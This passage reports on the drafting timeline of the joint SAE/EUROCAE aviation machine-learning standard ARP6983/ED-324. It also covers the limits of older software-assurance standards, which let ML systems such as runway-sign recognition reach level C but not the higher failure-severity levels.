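SAE International and its European counterpart EUROCAE are writing the industry standard together, so it has two names, ARP6983 and ED-324. Their joint committee has existed since 2019. EUROCAE's *Open Consultation for ED-324* (2025) invited comments on a draft in August 2025. That same month, SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), a presentation to the US Federal Aviation Administration, gave a publication target of June 2026. In late October 2026, EUROCAE's *WG-114*, the working group's web page, still listed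 the standard as a draft, with a new target of 31 December 2026. The same page gives a target of June 2027 for a document on how to apply the standard to particular uses.

Until then, developers have to rely on older aviation standards, which assume that engineers write software from detailed requirements. Christensen and colleagues cite work showing that some machine learning systems, such as a network that recognises runway signs, can meet these standards up to level C, the middle of five levels based on how serious a failure would be. A collision avoidance system whose failure could destroy an aircraft would need to meet a higher level, for which they say the standard methods aren't enough.
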